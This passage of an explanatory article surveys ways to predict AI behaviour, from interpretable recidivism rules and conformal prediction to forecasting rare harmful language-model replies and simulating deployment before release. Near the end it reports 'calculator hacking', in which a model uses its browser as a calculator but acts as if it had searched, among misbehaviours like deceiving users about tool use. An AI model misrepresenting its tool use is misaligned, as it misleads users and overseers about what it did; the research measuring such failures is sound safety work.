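The first rule doesn't apply to a 22-year-old man with two prior offences, because he is over 20. The second does, so the list predicts an arrest. He can also work out what would change the prediction. With only one prior offence, the list would predict no arrest. It will also predict no arrest when he turns 24, if he has no new offences by then. With four prior offences, the third rule would predict an arrest at any age.

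People can object to this list before a court uses it on anyone. For example, they can object that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offence, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three offences. A judge can also see that it ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, with similar rates of both kinds of error. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions about 67 percent. Anyone can work out a simple rule's output for a defendant beforehand, but that output is still wrong for roughly one defendant in three.

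Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, the share of defendants with at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 73\%$$

With three factors, it is about 3 percent.

COMPAS is hard to predict mainly because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A law requiring publication would then achieve much of what she wants for COMPAS, although few defendants would work through its 130 factors.

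A points score is another kind of interpretable model. The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes one that predicts reoffending from age and prior arrests. A 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets one point, which is below the threshold for predicting another arrest. At 23, or with 11 prior arrests, she would have scored above it.

### Where simple models fall short

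The same chapter is less optimistic about simple models than Rudin is. It says people expect them, for many problems, to be less accurate than complex ones, or at least harder to build. Rudin accepts that simple models take more work, and one of her collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical points score by hand. But she argues that when the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

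Newer comparisons on tables of data partly support her. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven complex methods with seven kinds of additive model, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. Across 20 datasets, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But a reader has to look up a value on every curve, which is more work than following three rules. Complex methods are also improving. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a large neural network for tables that outperformed earlier methods on datasets with up to 10,000 rows.

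Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A lender's report, for example, would show how much accuracy it gains by using a model its applicants can't predict.

Simple rules don't work for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's group instead built neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might compare the bird's head and throat with those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarity scores. The network calculates its label from these comparisons, so the explanation is faithful. The networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based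 on. But a person can't work out the similarity scores by hand, so knowing which parts the network compares is not enough to predict the label.

### Language models with readable parts

Nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce a conversation, so researchers have tried to make parts of language models readable instead. One approach makes a model score its input on named concepts before it reaches a decision. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues reported that such models could classify texts about as accurately as ordinary ones. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a larger model designed to let users trace each word it writes to such concepts. Tracing makes an answer easier to review, but it is still a post hoc explanation because the model has already written the word.

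Another approach is to remove most of a model's connections. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost every weight was zero. Quoted text in Python code must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with, and the researchers could trace how a model chooses that mark. One component detects the opening quotation mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and a third copies this information to the end of the text. A reader who understands these components can predict which mark the model will write, even in programs the model has never seen.

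That is real predictability, but only for one very small task. The researchers said it was still a challenge to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even Gemma-3-27B, which the CHIVE researchers found hard to predict, has 27 billion weights.

### Forecasting success instead of behaviour

People who use a complex system often don't need to know everything it will do. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a research field based on this idea in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They want to anticipate measurable outcomes, such as whether a system will succeed or cause harm. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, they ask whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, rather than whether anyone can explain it afterwards.

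Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5 percent on average. One does worse on more winding roads, another does worse in fog, and two others fail in no obvious pattern. A passenger can avoid the fog-related failures by waiting for clear weather, but has no similar way to avoid failures without a pattern. The researchers therefore think predictability should come before performance.

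To make such forecasts for language models, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales. Most scales describe an ability or a field of knowledge that the question demands, such as logical reasoning or natural science. Ratings run from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in a thousand could meet a demand of level 4. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people.

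A model's level on each scale is the demand at which it succeeds half of the time. For example, one 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family had levels between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical school mathematics question had demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5 percent of such questions right. On very hard competition problems, with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it got 13.3 percent right. These levels can be used to explain the model's failures as well as to forecast its performance.

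Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor uses a question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. The table compares these predictors with a language model that the researchers trained to make the same forecast from the text of the question. As in the CHIVE test, the score measures how well a predictor ranks questions the model got right above those it got wrong, and random guessing would score 0.5.

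| Questions | Predictor using ratings | Predictor using the text |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings therefore helped most on unfamiliar questions, though accuracy still fell. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but the score for the reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers suspect they had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models. By December 2026, all 15 models in the study were well behind the strongest available, so forecasting current models would require even harder questions.

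Microsoft's web article *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88 percent accurate on new tasks. That figure probably comes from the 0.88 score for GPT-4o, which measures how well the predictor ranks questions from familiar tasks.

A forecast of whether a system will be right also does not specify what it will decide. Suppose a predictor gives a lender's model an 80 percent chance of judging an applicant correctly. The applicant can use this to predict the model's decision only if she already knows whether she deserves the loan.

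### Averages are easier than single answers

Forecasts of a system's overall score can be good even when forecasts of single answers are poor. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, some public facts about it and a few sample questions, and asked what share of a benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly. On four of five large benchmarks, these estimates explained 69 to 91 percent of the differences between systems. Claude's ratings of question difficulty explained only 7 to 42 percent of the differences between questions.

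The forecasts of overall scores were less accurate for new benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, Claude picked the better of two systems only 2 percentage points more often than a rule of always picking the newer system, and that difference may be due to chance.

Companies also want to forecast the abilities of models that don't exist yet. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used several thousand models to estimate the best accuracy a developer can expect from a given amount of training computation. They fitted curves to older models and checked them against later ones. On four of six tasks, the share of later models at or below the estimated limit was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, later models kept raising the limit. A lender's forecast of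 next year's approval rate could fail in the same way, because it also assumes that the trend in its data will continue.

### A bound from 99 past cases

Conformal prediction can add a guarantee to almost any forecast. Suppose a debt adviser has built a rough formula to forecast the score that a lender's secret model will give a client. The adviser compares the formula's forecasts with the true scores of 99 past clients and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.08, the next client's score is guaranteed to have at least a 90 percent chance of being within 0.08 of the forecast.

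The proof needs no knowledge of the lender's model. If the new client is drawn in the same way as the old ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order of size. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90 in 100. For n past cases and a permitted failure rate α, the adviser uses the error with rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 90. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof, which also shows that the method can't provide a useful bound from too few cases. For 90 percent, the adviser needs at least nine.

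If the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, a client with a forecast of 0.61 can expect a score between 0.53 and 0.69, and so an approval. For a client with a forecast of 0.55, the range is 0.47 to 0.63, so the decision could go either way. A better formula would narrow the ranges, but the guarantee holds even for a bad one. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains that the method can also produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with the chosen probability. For an uncertain loan application, the set may be "approve or refuse", which includes the right answer but doesn't help the client predict it.

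The only condition is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. This condition fails if the lender retrains its model or if a recession brings in a different kind of client.

The guarantee also holds only on average. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses that it does not apply to any individual case. Suppose a tenth of the adviser's clients are self-employed. The bound could be right for every client with an employer and wrong for every self-employed one, and still be right 90 percent of the time, as the adviser promised.

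### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Ninety percent is far too low a standard for dangerous failures. A company may test a language model on thousands of prompts before release, but users will send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of failures that never occurred in testing.

They use the fact that a prompt which produces a safe reply once may produce a harmful one on another try. Each test prompt therefore has some probability p of a harmful reply, which researchers can measure even if it is tiny. Jones and colleagues convert these probabilities to a different scale,

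$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and look at the ten riskiest test prompts. On this scale, the risk of the worst prompt tends to rise along a straight line as the number of prompts grows tenfold, then tenfold again. Extending the line gives a forecast for more prompts than anyone has tested.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 prompts. Between them, −log p falls from 10 to 7, so the forecast multiplies it by 0.7 for every further tenfold step.

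| How rare the prompt is | −log p | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 9% |

Testers who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no harmful replies. But the forecast is that a million prompts would include one that produces a harmful reply in about one of every eleven tries.

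Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but the 900 prompts alone would not have revealed the risk. Across all their settings for this kind of misuse, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

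Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Even then, a small test may miss a rare but especially risky kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was about 60 times too low.

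Forecasts based only on common prompts cannot succeed if a model's behaviour on those prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast behaviour on the large set from the small one, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. To keep this training from making a model riskier when the forecast was too high, they allowed only changes that lowered a prompt's risk. In two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a maze with rare traps, the training cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of about 60 and 14. The models also became safer in the worst cases. The method requires no explanation of how the model works.

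### Forecasts checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts more common misbehaviour. The researchers take real conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts how many of these replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare the two results.

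When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 84 percent of the time. Where OpenAI's older method of testing with difficult prompts also gave a forecast, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the older method 54 percent. But for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more accurate mainly for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot.

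The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers think engineers can reduce these differences.

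Even with a perfect forecast of 35 cases in 100,000, a user would not know whether the reply on the screen is one of them. The simulation is also likely to miss failures that are too rare for its sample size. If a disastrous reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of containing one.

Forecasts are also less accurate when the conversations they are based on are less similar to future ones. Forecasts based on recent conversations from OpenAI's own service were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024.
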